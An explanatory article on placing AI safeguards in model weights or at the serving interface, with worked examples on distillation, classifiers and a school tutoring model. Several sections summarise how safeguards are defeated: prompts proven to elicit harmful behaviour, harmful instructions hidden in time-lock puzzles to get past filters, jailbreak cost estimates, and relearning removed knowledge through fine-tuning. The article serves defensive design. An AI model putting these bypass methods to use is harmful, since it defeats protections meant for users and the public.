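# Where safeguards can sit in a served AI system: in the trained model or at the interface

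## The parts of a served model and who controls them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it responds, and a big model has hundreds of billions of them. Most users never work with the weights directly. They type into a website or an app, which sends their words over a network to a company's servers. Software there passes the words to the model and sends back the answer, a process engineers call serving the model.

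Developers add safeguards to keep a model from helping with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they can place these safeguards in the model's weights or at the interface. An embedded safeguard is part of the weights and goes wherever they go. It might be a trained habit of refusing, or a gap in the model's knowledge because the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. An interface safeguard is software between the user and the weights, and it covers only the requests that pass through it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, groups its members' protections in much the same way. Filtering training data, removing knowledge after training and training refusals change the model itself. Safety classifiers (separate models or detectors that flag unsafe requests or answers), identity checks and limits on what the model can access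 work from outside it.

Different companies often control the weights and the software around them, so it helps to know who can change each part before asking where a safeguard belongs.

### One request, from message to answer

Suppose a shopper asks an online pharmacy's chat assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together. The pharmacy built the assistant but rents the model from a cloud company. The deployer is whoever runs the model and uses it to answer users' requests. Here two firms share that role, with the cloud company as the host and the pharmacy as the host's business customer.

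The request begins with two account checks. The pharmacy's software checks the shopper's login, and the host checks the pharmacy's credentials. Each firm sets its own rules, which can require much more than a password. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity verification, tiers of access for different users, and geographic restrictions.

The pharmacy's software then puts a system prompt, which contains the deployer's instructions to the model, before the question. The instructions might be to discuss only products in stock and to send dosage questions to a human pharmacist. The pharmacy can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model. A system prompt can also adjust behaviour that the developer trained in. For example, Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical notes on new models, describes a model whose system message sets how much effort it spends on an answer.

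The next part is an input classifier, which screens the request. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The pharmacy picks the policies, such as banned topics or words, and the check runs only if the pharmacy's call to the model refers to it. AWS checks the input against all the policies in parallel to save time. If the input breaks one, the shopper sees a stock message chosen by the pharmacy, and AWS discards the model's work. AWS maintains the classifiers and updates them automatically, so the software that applies the pharmacy's policies can change while the policies stay the same.

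Microsoft keeps more control over these checks. By default, it applies a set of them, which it calls a guardrail. Account owners can adjust how severe content must be before the system flags it, but only customers Microsoft has approved can turn off detection of hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content. Under the 2025 rules in Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, however, any customer could turn off the detector for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

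The text now reaches the weights as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The weights don't change during a request. The host chooses which weights to load, but only someone who trains the model can change them. Several interfaces can also use the same weights. For example, Anthropic serves Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from the same underlying model with different safeguards.

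Sampling software turns the model's probabilities into an answer by drawing one token, adding it to the text, running the model again and repeating this until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 shifts them to about 81%, 14% and 5%. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 to test models on mathematics. The host runs this software and therefore decides whether the pharmacy may change the settings.

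Last, an output classifier screens the answer. AWS passes a clean answer through. Otherwise it substitutes the stock message or masks sensitive information, depending on how the pharmacy set it up. Some detectors, known as probes, read the main model's internal activity instead of its text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model. They also need access to the model while it computes, so only the party running the weights can install one.

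If the assistant can also act, for instance by looking up a prescription, the model sends requests to tools and receives the results. Microsoft offers two more checkpoints for such agents, one on what the model proposes to send to a tool and one on what the tool returns. An agent's guardrail completely overrides the one on its underlying model, so a customer who sets strict checks on the model but attaches a laxer guardrail to the agent ends up with the laxer one.

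The shopper, meanwhile, controls the message and nothing else.

### How distillation and fine-tuning set the weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, set out the basic method. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the possible outputs, which the authors called soft targets, and training can also use the correct answers.

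To do this, the distiller needs a number for how far apart the two models are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write q(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and p(v) for the student's. Then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) × ln[q(v) / p(v)],

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

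Go back to the pharmacy, and pretend that only three tokens can open the answer: "Ask" (as in "Ask a pharmacist"), "Yes" and "No".

| Next token | Teacher, q | Student, p | q × ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.877 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.183 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.110 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.584 |

The loss is 0.584, nearly all of it because the student gives "Ask" too low a probability. Training changes the student's score for each token in proportion to q − p, which is 0.5 for "Ask", −0.3 for "Yes" and −0.2 for "No". If the student's probabilities after some steps are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the loss has fallen to 0.023. A real run repeats this at every position in a large number of texts.

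Implementations often minimise the cross-entropy, −Σ q(v) × ln p(v), instead of the KL divergence. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that this makes no difference because cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. In the example, that is 0.584 + 0.802 = 1.386. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy also lowers the KL divergence, and vice versa.

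Distillation can use text from either the teacher or the student. In off-policy distillation, the student learns to reproduce text generated by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, which lets the teacher correct mistakes it would never have made. The loss is then usually reversed, to KL(p‖q), which weights each token by how often the student generates it. In the example above, a student that generates "Yes" incurs a penalty of ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, and the average penalty over its choices is 0.537. Li and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

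A distiller cannot always see the teacher's probabilities. Song and Zheng explain that a distiller with access only to text can still train the student on the teacher's generated answers, treating each token as the correct one.

Ordinary fine-tuning also works this way. It trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, each of which supplies a single correct token at each position. If the example reads "Ask a pharmacist", the target for "Ask" is 1.00 and the target for the other two tokens is zero. The loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61, and the example doesn't show that "Yes" would have been a more likely alternative than "No". The examples may come from people, old records or another model. When they come from another model, the training run is both fine-tuning and distillation.

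OpenAI's fine-tuning guide sets a minimum of only 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Both methods adjust the same weights that carry the embedded safeguards, so whoever picks the training examples can also change those safeguards, intentionally or not.

### Four roles, often fewer companies

Four roles recur. The teacher's provider supplies the model that the student imitates. The distiller trains the student and so decides what its weights contain. Anyone who fine-tunes a model also counts as a distiller. The deployer serves the resulting model, and the user sends it requests.

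The AI company Thinking Machines fills two of these roles, distiller and host. It trained its model Inkling using data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). That makes Thinking Machines the distiller and Moonshot a teacher's provider. Moonshot influenced Inkling only through the text that its model supplied. Raschka places that data at the start of Inkling's post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text. Most of the computing in that stage then went into reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Thinking Machines is also a host because it runs Tinker, a service on which customers can fine-tune Inkling.

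Roles can also overlap within one job. OpenAI describes how a customer can collect good answers from a large OpenAI model, such as GPT-4.1, and use them to train a smaller one, GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI provides the teacher, runs the training and serves the student. The two seem to share the distiller's role, since OpenAI can refuse the job but the customer decides what the student is trained to do by choosing the examples.

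In other cases, the roles are split among several parties. A Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) told existing customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Microsoft would keep offering fine-tuning for those two OpenAI models. OpenAI made the original weights, Microsoft hosts the retraining, a business supplies the training examples, and that business's customers are the users.

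### Three arrangements for holding the weights

How much each party controls depends mostly on who holds a copy of the weights.

**The deployer keeps the weights on its own servers.** Every request goes through the deployer's path, so the account checks, classifiers and embedded safeguards all stay in force. Users can't remove any of them. A business customer can loosen whatever the deployer allows. An AWS customer can leave out the guardrail, while a Microsoft customer can freely adjust the severity thresholds of the main content filters but needs approval to turn those filters off. The deployer can change anything in the path at any time, and can also replace the weights or stop serving them.

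**A host fine-tunes the weights for a customer.** The customer uploads examples, and the host updates the weights and returns a name the customer can use to call the new model. In OpenAI's version, the customer receives only this name, and OpenAI keeps the weights. The host's interface safeguards can therefore remain in place, but the customer's examples may have altered the safeguards embedded in the model.

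Hosts can add checks against this. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4 generation of models, describes two. Microsoft screens the training data before fine-tuning starts, and the job fails if harmful content exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers come up too often. Customers cannot change the thresholds for either check, even if they have customised their ordinary content filters.

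The host also decides how long customers can fine-tune models and use the results. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and active customers will no longer be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base model. It will retire GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

**Anyone can download the weights.** A model released this way is called an open-weight model. One example is Inkling, whose Apache 2.0 licence lets developers download, run and fine-tune it, according to IBM. The embedded safeguards come with the weights and stay unchanged until someone retrains the model, which anyone with the weights and enough computing power may try. The download does not include the original developer's interface safeguards. Whoever runs the copy becomes its deployer and decides whether to add interface safeguards.

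Inkling's size still limits who can run it in practice. It has 975 billion parameters, another word for weights, which would take up nearly 490 gigabytes even at four bits each. Many people will therefore use it through a host, and that host's controls will apply to them. But they can switch to another host or to their own hardware, so the checks on Tinker apply only to people who choose to use Tinker.

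The developer keeps a legal control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights and any modified version, and downloading them counts as agreement. Tinker customers must also accept that service's terms. No software in the downloaded file enforces either document, so the developer has to address a breach through legal means.

The table below shows who controls each part when each role belongs to a different party. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls everything in the distiller's, host's and business customer's rows.

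| Party | Weights | System prompt and sampling | Classifiers | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's provider | Its own model's; reaches the student's only through the outputs it supplies | None | None | Who may query the teacher, if it alone serves it |
| Distiller | What the student learns, and from whom | None | None | None |
| Deployer: host | Which set to load, and for how long | Runs the sampling; sets what customers may adjust | Maintains them; sets how far customers may loosen them | Which businesses get access |
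| Deployer: business customer | Through uploaded examples, where the host allows it | Writes the system prompt | Chooses policies within the host's limits | Which users get access |
| User | None | None | None | Their own login |

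## Deciding where each safeguard belongs

A company that doesn't want its model to explain how to make explosives has several options. It can train a refusal into the weights, write an instruction in the system prompt, or run a classifier on every request. It can also do all three, but each one costs money and will sometimes block a harmless question. Four questions help with the choice:

- Does the control depend on facts that aren't in the text the model receives?
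- Must it keep working after the weights leave the deployer?
- Must the deployer be able to change it within hours?
- What does it cost to refuse a harmless request?

A model computes its answer from its weights and the text it is given. It has no record of who is asking, what the same person asked last week, or which laws have passed since its training. The deployer can add some of these facts, such as the user's age, to the system prompt, and the model will usually take them into account. Software that checks the fact directly is more dependable. For example, a counter in the account system stops a user after exactly 50 requests, regardless of what the user writes.

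When someone downloads a model's weights, only the safeguards embedded in the model go with them. The developer also can no longer see who is using the model. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it.

Safeguards at the interface are also faster to change. A system prompt takes minutes to edit, while changing the weights means collecting examples, training, and testing again for side effects. Any copies of the weights already downloaded keep the old behaviour.

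The cost of wrong refusals determines how suspicious a control should be. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request, and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p > R / (R + H).

If answering a harmful request would be 9,999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the control should refuse whenever p, the probability that the request is harmful, is above 1 in 10,000. If the two errors are equally bad, it should refuse only when p is above one half.

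R also varies between users, and an interface can apply a different threshold to each customer much more easily than the weights can. A refusal that makes no difference to most users can lose a security professional an afternoon of work. Two writers for the security training organisation SANS "rapidly hit a wall" when they tried Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity work in 2026.

If a safeguard depends on outside facts or must keep working after the model is released, that can rule out a placement completely. Speed and the downsides of refusals usually just make one placement better than another.

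### Eight requirements for a tutoring assistant

Suppose a company distils a 3-billion-parameter science and maths tutor for pupils aged 11 to 16. Most pupils use it on the company's website. Some schools have poor internet connections, so the company also gives them a copy of the weights, which is about 1.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight and can run on a laptop. The company deploys the model on the website, and each of these schools deploys its own copy.

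| Requirement | Needs outside facts? | Needed in school copies? | Must change within hours? | Cost of a wrong refusal | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse help with weapons | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Low | Weights, plus a classifier on the website |
| Refuse sexual content involving children | No | Yes | No | Almost none | Weights, plus a classifier on the website |
| Give hints, not finished homework | Yes: what the teacher set | Yes | Sometimes | Moderate | Habit of hinting in the weights; teacher's settings in the system prompt |
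| Keep the persona of a patient tutor called Juno | No | Preferably | No | None | Tone in the weights; name in the system prompt |
| Follow regional rules on age and consent | Yes: location, age, current law | Yes | Sometimes | Moderate | Interface |
| Limit each pupil to 50 requests a day | Yes: identity and a running count | No | Sometimes | Low | Interface |
| Suspend accounts that keep seeking harmful help | Yes: request history | Preferably | Yes | High | Interface, with human review |
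| Apply an emergency patch | No | Yes | Yes | Moderate, for a few days | Interface first, weights later |

The daily limit is the easiest safeguard to place. It belongs at the interface, because the model's weights don't record how much anyone has used it. The school copies don't need a limit, because they run on the schools' own laptops at no cost to the company.

The weapons refusal goes into the weights because a school copy may have no other protection. The website adds a classifier to catch some of what the tutor misses, though the classifier also makes errors. The Frontier Model Forum describes such layering as normal practice and notes that a model with stronger trained behaviour might need fewer access restrictions.

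For homework, the company trains the tutor to give hints by default and lets teachers allow full solutions through the system prompt. The company could instead train in a serving-time switch, a behaviour in the weights that the deployer turns on or off. The persona matters least, because no one is hurt if the tutor fails to call itself Juno.

The emergency patch belongs first at the interface and then in the trained model. Suppose a teacher reports on Monday morning that certain questions lead the tutor to recommend a dangerous home experiment. By noon the company blocks similar questions on the website, even though the block also catches some harmless chemistry questions. It then adds corrected examples to the next training run and narrows the block once the retrained model is in service. A school's own copy stays faulty until the school installs the new version, which the company can't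 force it to do.

Regional rules are the hardest to place because they depend on facts outside the text and should also apply in the schools, where the company runs no servers. No placement gives the company firm control over both its own service and the schools' copy. It can include checking software with the weights, which a school could remove, make the school responsible by contract, or withhold the copy. The schools would also take on substantial work. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models served over a network include some built-in safety mechanisms, such as content filters, while developers using open models face duplicated tools that often don't work together.

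### Is safety a property of the model?

Some researchers doubt that safeguards in the weights can do much against misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) argues that whether a request is misuse depends on context the model doesn't have. Its main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention only an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

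They say the same about biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also think reviewing accounts is easier than training a model to judge each request. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests together, and sometimes at the attack that followed, and so can estimate p in the formula above much more accurately.

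In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the weakness of trained refusals inherent and unlikely to be fixable. One possible remedy is to tell the model much more about the user. They object that this breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and that it gives attackers a new way to steal personal data. They do credit training with reducing harmful and biased outputs and with making attacks harder for casual attackers.

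Much of the tutoring example supports the paper's case for safeguards at the interface. The paper notes that a model doesn't know whether a task is part of the user's homework. A quadratic equation looks the same in a homework set and in a revision book, so the tutor needs the teacher's settings. Regional rules, the request limit and account suspensions also depend on information from outside the conversation.

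The weapons refusal fits their argument less well. Their argument is about general-purpose models, which would lose many legitimate uses if they refused all bioengineering questions. The tutor's distiller knows part of the context before training starts, namely that the users are schoolchildren who want help with school science. Refusing every question about growing dangerous bacteria makes the tutor very little less useful to them.

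Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar tradeoff in a footnote on intimate images. A model can't tell whether the person shown has consented, but they think refusing all such requests is worthwhile, while refusing all requests to write emails would be hard to justify. They also make an outright exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. By their reasoning, at least two of the eight requirements can be trained into the weights. The weapons refusal still won't stop someone whose questions each look like schoolwork.

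Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The school copies are the best evidence for this view, because the trained refusal may be the only working safeguard on a classroom laptop with no classifier. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models isn't useless. They mainly disagree about how much alignment can achieve, which seems to depend on how narrow the product is and who holds the weights.

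A narrow enough product can make the model's behaviour almost irrelevant. Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is. The tutoring company could protect its quiz marking this way by allowing only "correct" and "incorrect". It can't do the same for explanations, which need free text and carry most of the risk.

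*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces the disagreement to two traditions. Safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, weather and speed limits, which the paper calls downstream safety. Researchers working on large language models usually assess what a model could do in any setting, which it calls upstream safety. The tutoring company needs both, because it knows how pupils use its website but not what will happen to every copy of the model.

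### A theoretical limit on trained refusals

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely, but it rarely brings the probability to zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can still elicit a harmful answer, however rare such answers have become.

They treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

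P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

α is the weight of the badly behaved part, P₋, before the user types anything. A prompt changes this weight as evidence changes a probability. If the prompt is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊, the model's continuation will look more like P₋. β uses the KL divergence from the previous section to measure how strongly each sentence can separate the two parts. Each suitable sentence typically multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by at least e^β.

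Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1. To bring the model's average score within a margin ε of the bad part's level, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4].

For Meta's Llama models and two test behaviours, they estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If ln(1/α) is 18 and β is 5, the bad part starts with a weight of about 1 in 66 million, and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 148. After four sentences, the odds are roughly 7 to 1 in its favour. With ε set to 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 sentences.

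Extra training helps little because α appears inside a logarithm. In this example, making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences to the length that the theorem guarantees to be enough. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds 0.9. A protective system prompt helps more, since the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

Training may even weaken the safeguard it is meant to provide. Wolf and colleagues found experimentally that β was about five times larger in a model after it was trained to behave well than before. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

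Besides a non-zero probability, the proof requires that the two parts stay distinguishable as the prompt grows and that the bad part stay bad whatever the prompt. The theory also assumes that every sentence has a true behaviour score, and it covers only the next sentence the model writes. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two parts from a real model, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins, and their estimates of α and β are approximate. Even so, they predicted that about three sentences would be enough to change the behaviour of Llama 2 13B chat, and it changed at a similar length.

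The theorem assumes that users can write prompts of any length, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help. But a limit of three or four sentences would also stop a pupil from pasting in a long word problem.

The theorem also doesn't cover knowledge. A prompt might get the tutor to try to describe a weapon, but it can't bring out facts the tutor never learned. The user could still supply those facts, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a weakness of removing knowledge from models.

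### A theoretical limit on filters

The company's classifier may not stop everything that gets past the tutor's training. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve.

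For example, starting with 2 and squaring it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut by replacing that exponent with 4, its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and computing 2⁴ = 16. With huge primes and a very large number of squarings, only the puzzle's maker can use the shortcut. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so more computers don't help.

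Ball and colleagues imagine a harmful instruction locked inside such a puzzle and disguised as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter with much less time can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. The filter must therefore let both through or block both.

This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, lacks full access to its weights, and lets most harmless prompts through. Above all, the theorem proves only that vulnerable models exist. Ball and colleagues construct one that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, which an ordinary tutor doesn't do. They admit that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum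 contracts that seemed theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

The assumption about speed may not hold for the tutor. It has only 3 billion parameters, so the company could screen requests with a larger model, perhaps even the teacher. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would need safeguards of its own and could simply replace the model. The objection is fair for the largest models, but the company distilled its tutor to save money and might accept a slower check on the few requests that look suspicious.

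Their other results cover stronger filters under different assumptions. A filter with more computing power than the model can still fail if the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. A similar result applies to filters that screen answers, when the harm is itself hard to recognise. Checking a business plan for hidden discrimination is closer to that case than checking a chemistry answer for a bomb recipe.

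Ball and colleagues conclude that filters working from outside the model can't guarantee safety. A probe that reads the model's internal activity falls outside the assumptions of their main theorem, but that doesn't mean it will catch everything. Together the two papers are a reason not to rely on either placement alone. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies the combination. It examines training that lowers the probability of harmful text without making it zero, used alongside filters with limited computing power.

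### What the theorems leave out

Neither result shows how practical a bypass would be. A proof that some prompt exists doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find it, how many failed attempts the company's staff would see first, or whether the answer would be useful. Wolf and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring this, but it was run directly on a downloadable model, with no classifiers or account suspensions to get past.

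The cost of jailbreaking a model varies widely. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports running the same attacks on four leading models. It estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

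These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could do better. But the models differ by more than a hundredfold, which neither theorem predicts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the best-protected models take longer to break, although vulnerabilities remain.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives its own proof that no one can promise a perfect guardrail in general. It recommends setting a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and adversary. The tutoring company could require its website to answer fewer than 1 in 200 weapons requests from an attacker with $1,000 and a month to spend. A tester can check that requirement, but can't check a promise that the tutor will never explain a weapon.

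## Choosing and filtering what the student learns from

The tutoring company can keep dangerous facts out of the tutor by choosing its training text at two stages. The tutor first learns from a very large collection of general text, which is called pretraining, and later from the teacher's answers. If the company starts from a model that someone else pretrained, it can choose the text only for the second stage.

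### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

Several large developers have said that they filter harmful material out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The researchers tested filtering openly by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents about dual-use biology, which can be used for medicine or weapons.

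The filter has two stages. The first is a keyword search. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and the filter flags any pretraining document that contains at least two of them. This step takes little compute and cleared about 92% of the documents. In the second stage, a small classifier checks only the flagged documents to identify those that concern the subject. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

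O'Brien and colleagues tried a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter removes every document the keywords flag, without using the classifier, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for most of pretraining but uses the classifier in a final, shorter stage, where it removed 5% of the documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option multiple-choice test for this kind of biology, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss in knowledge unrelated to biology.

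The most important result for the school copies is that the filtered models resisted relearning, the recovery of a removed capability through further training. Most safeguards added after pretraining fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the biology text the filter had targeted. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly defeated circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it didn't restore the targeted biology knowledge in the filtered models.

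O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think finding good training text would be harder, since the makers of the biology test and its documents reported spending over $200,000. That expense would deter a curious pupil and probably most criminals, but not a well-funded group with its own experts.

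A prompt can also supply the knowledge that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but none of the defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A school that connects its copy of the tutor to a search engine would therefore weaken the filter, though the team points out that a user with a search engine could read the same pages without the model. A host can also use this effect deliberately, by giving trusted users a database of sensitive material and withholding it from everyone else.

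Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. Their explanation is that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive or too willing to help without knowing anything precise. If they're right, the tutor needs refusal training as well. They also tried mixing in false biology, hoping the model would learn errors, but found no convincing benefit, and the false material often raised the filtered models' test scores.

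All of this evidence comes from models that were weak for their size, had no chat training and answered only test questions. Commercial practice may also be less targeted. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining filter that removed sexual content and personal data. It defers detection tailored to individual harms until future training runs. The developer then distilled from two teachers, one trained for ability and the other for safety.

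### Removing a capability on the way to the student

The tutoring company's teacher is probably a large general model that already knows far more than a school needs. Developers can train such a model to lose a capability, which researchers call unlearning, but a little fine-tuning usually restores it. The loss lasts much longer if the developer then distils the altered model into a new one, as Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Their method has three steps:

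1. Suppress the capability in the teacher. One way is to train it to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens whenever it meets unwanted material, while keeping its usual predictions elsewhere.
2. Prepare a student that has either fresh random weights or a damaged copy of the teacher's.
3. Distil the teacher's probabilities into the student until it performs nearly as well as the teacher on the wanted tasks.

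They tested this on two small models. One had 100 million parameters and learned from 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and they tried to remove its Korean. The other had 300 million parameters and learned arithmetic, and they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Before unlearning, the arithmetic model got about 87% right on both kinds of problem. Afterwards it scored about 80% on addition and subtraction and 1% on multiplication and division.

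To test relearning, Lee and colleagues then trained each model for 500 steps on the removed material (about 8 million tokens for Korean). They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and recorded the attacker's best result. Models that had only gone through unlearning recovered the material quickly, while students with fresh weights took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model that had never seen it. The benefit was smaller when the teacher's unlearning had gone badly. For example, after one method the arithmetic teacher scored only 62% on addition and subtraction and 7% on the problems it was supposed to lose.

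Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights only partly. Each weight of the student starts at

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_teacher + α × β × N,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to replace and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a teacher weight of 0.80 and a noise value of 0.50 give 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.35. Setting α to 0 keeps the teacher's weights as they are, and setting both α and β to 1 gives an entirely fresh student.

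A higher α made the students harder to retrain, but repairing them took more computing. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the computing used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. The choice of β mattered much less. At the strongest setting, the students resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing to produce. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires judging all of it.

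### Why the old weights relearn quickly

The student's starting weights matter even if its answers end up the same. Lee and colleagues tested this by training a model that knew Korean to match the outputs of one that had never seen Korean, on both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. They also trained a student with random weights to match the same outputs. In the relearning test, the model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the other two.

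Different weights can produce the same outputs, so training on outputs alone doesn't push a model to erase weights it no longer uses. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b. At first a = 1 and b = 5, so it outputs 5. Unlearning sets a to 0, which changes the output to 0 but leaves b at 5. A fresh student with a = 0 and b = 0.1 also outputs 0.

If we now train both models towards the answer 5 again, with a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01, the old model answers 1.25 after one step and the fresh one answers 0.0005. They differ because the correction to a is proportional to b. A real model has billions of weights in many layers, but the same thing can happen when unlearning blocks the use of some knowledge without erasing it.

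The tutor would have 3 billion parameters, 30 times as many as the English and Korean model. Lee and colleagues ran one test closer to that scale, on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. Their method made knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks harder to relearn, but it lowered scores on a broad test of general knowledge by 4.88% on average. Other methods showed a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining. A company that already plans to distil could use enough text at little extra cost, because it would be adding only the unlearning step.

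### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlearn-then-distil works because the student learns little beyond what the teacher's outputs show. But those outputs can contain information that a reader wouldn't notice. In 2025, a team led by Alex Cloud described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

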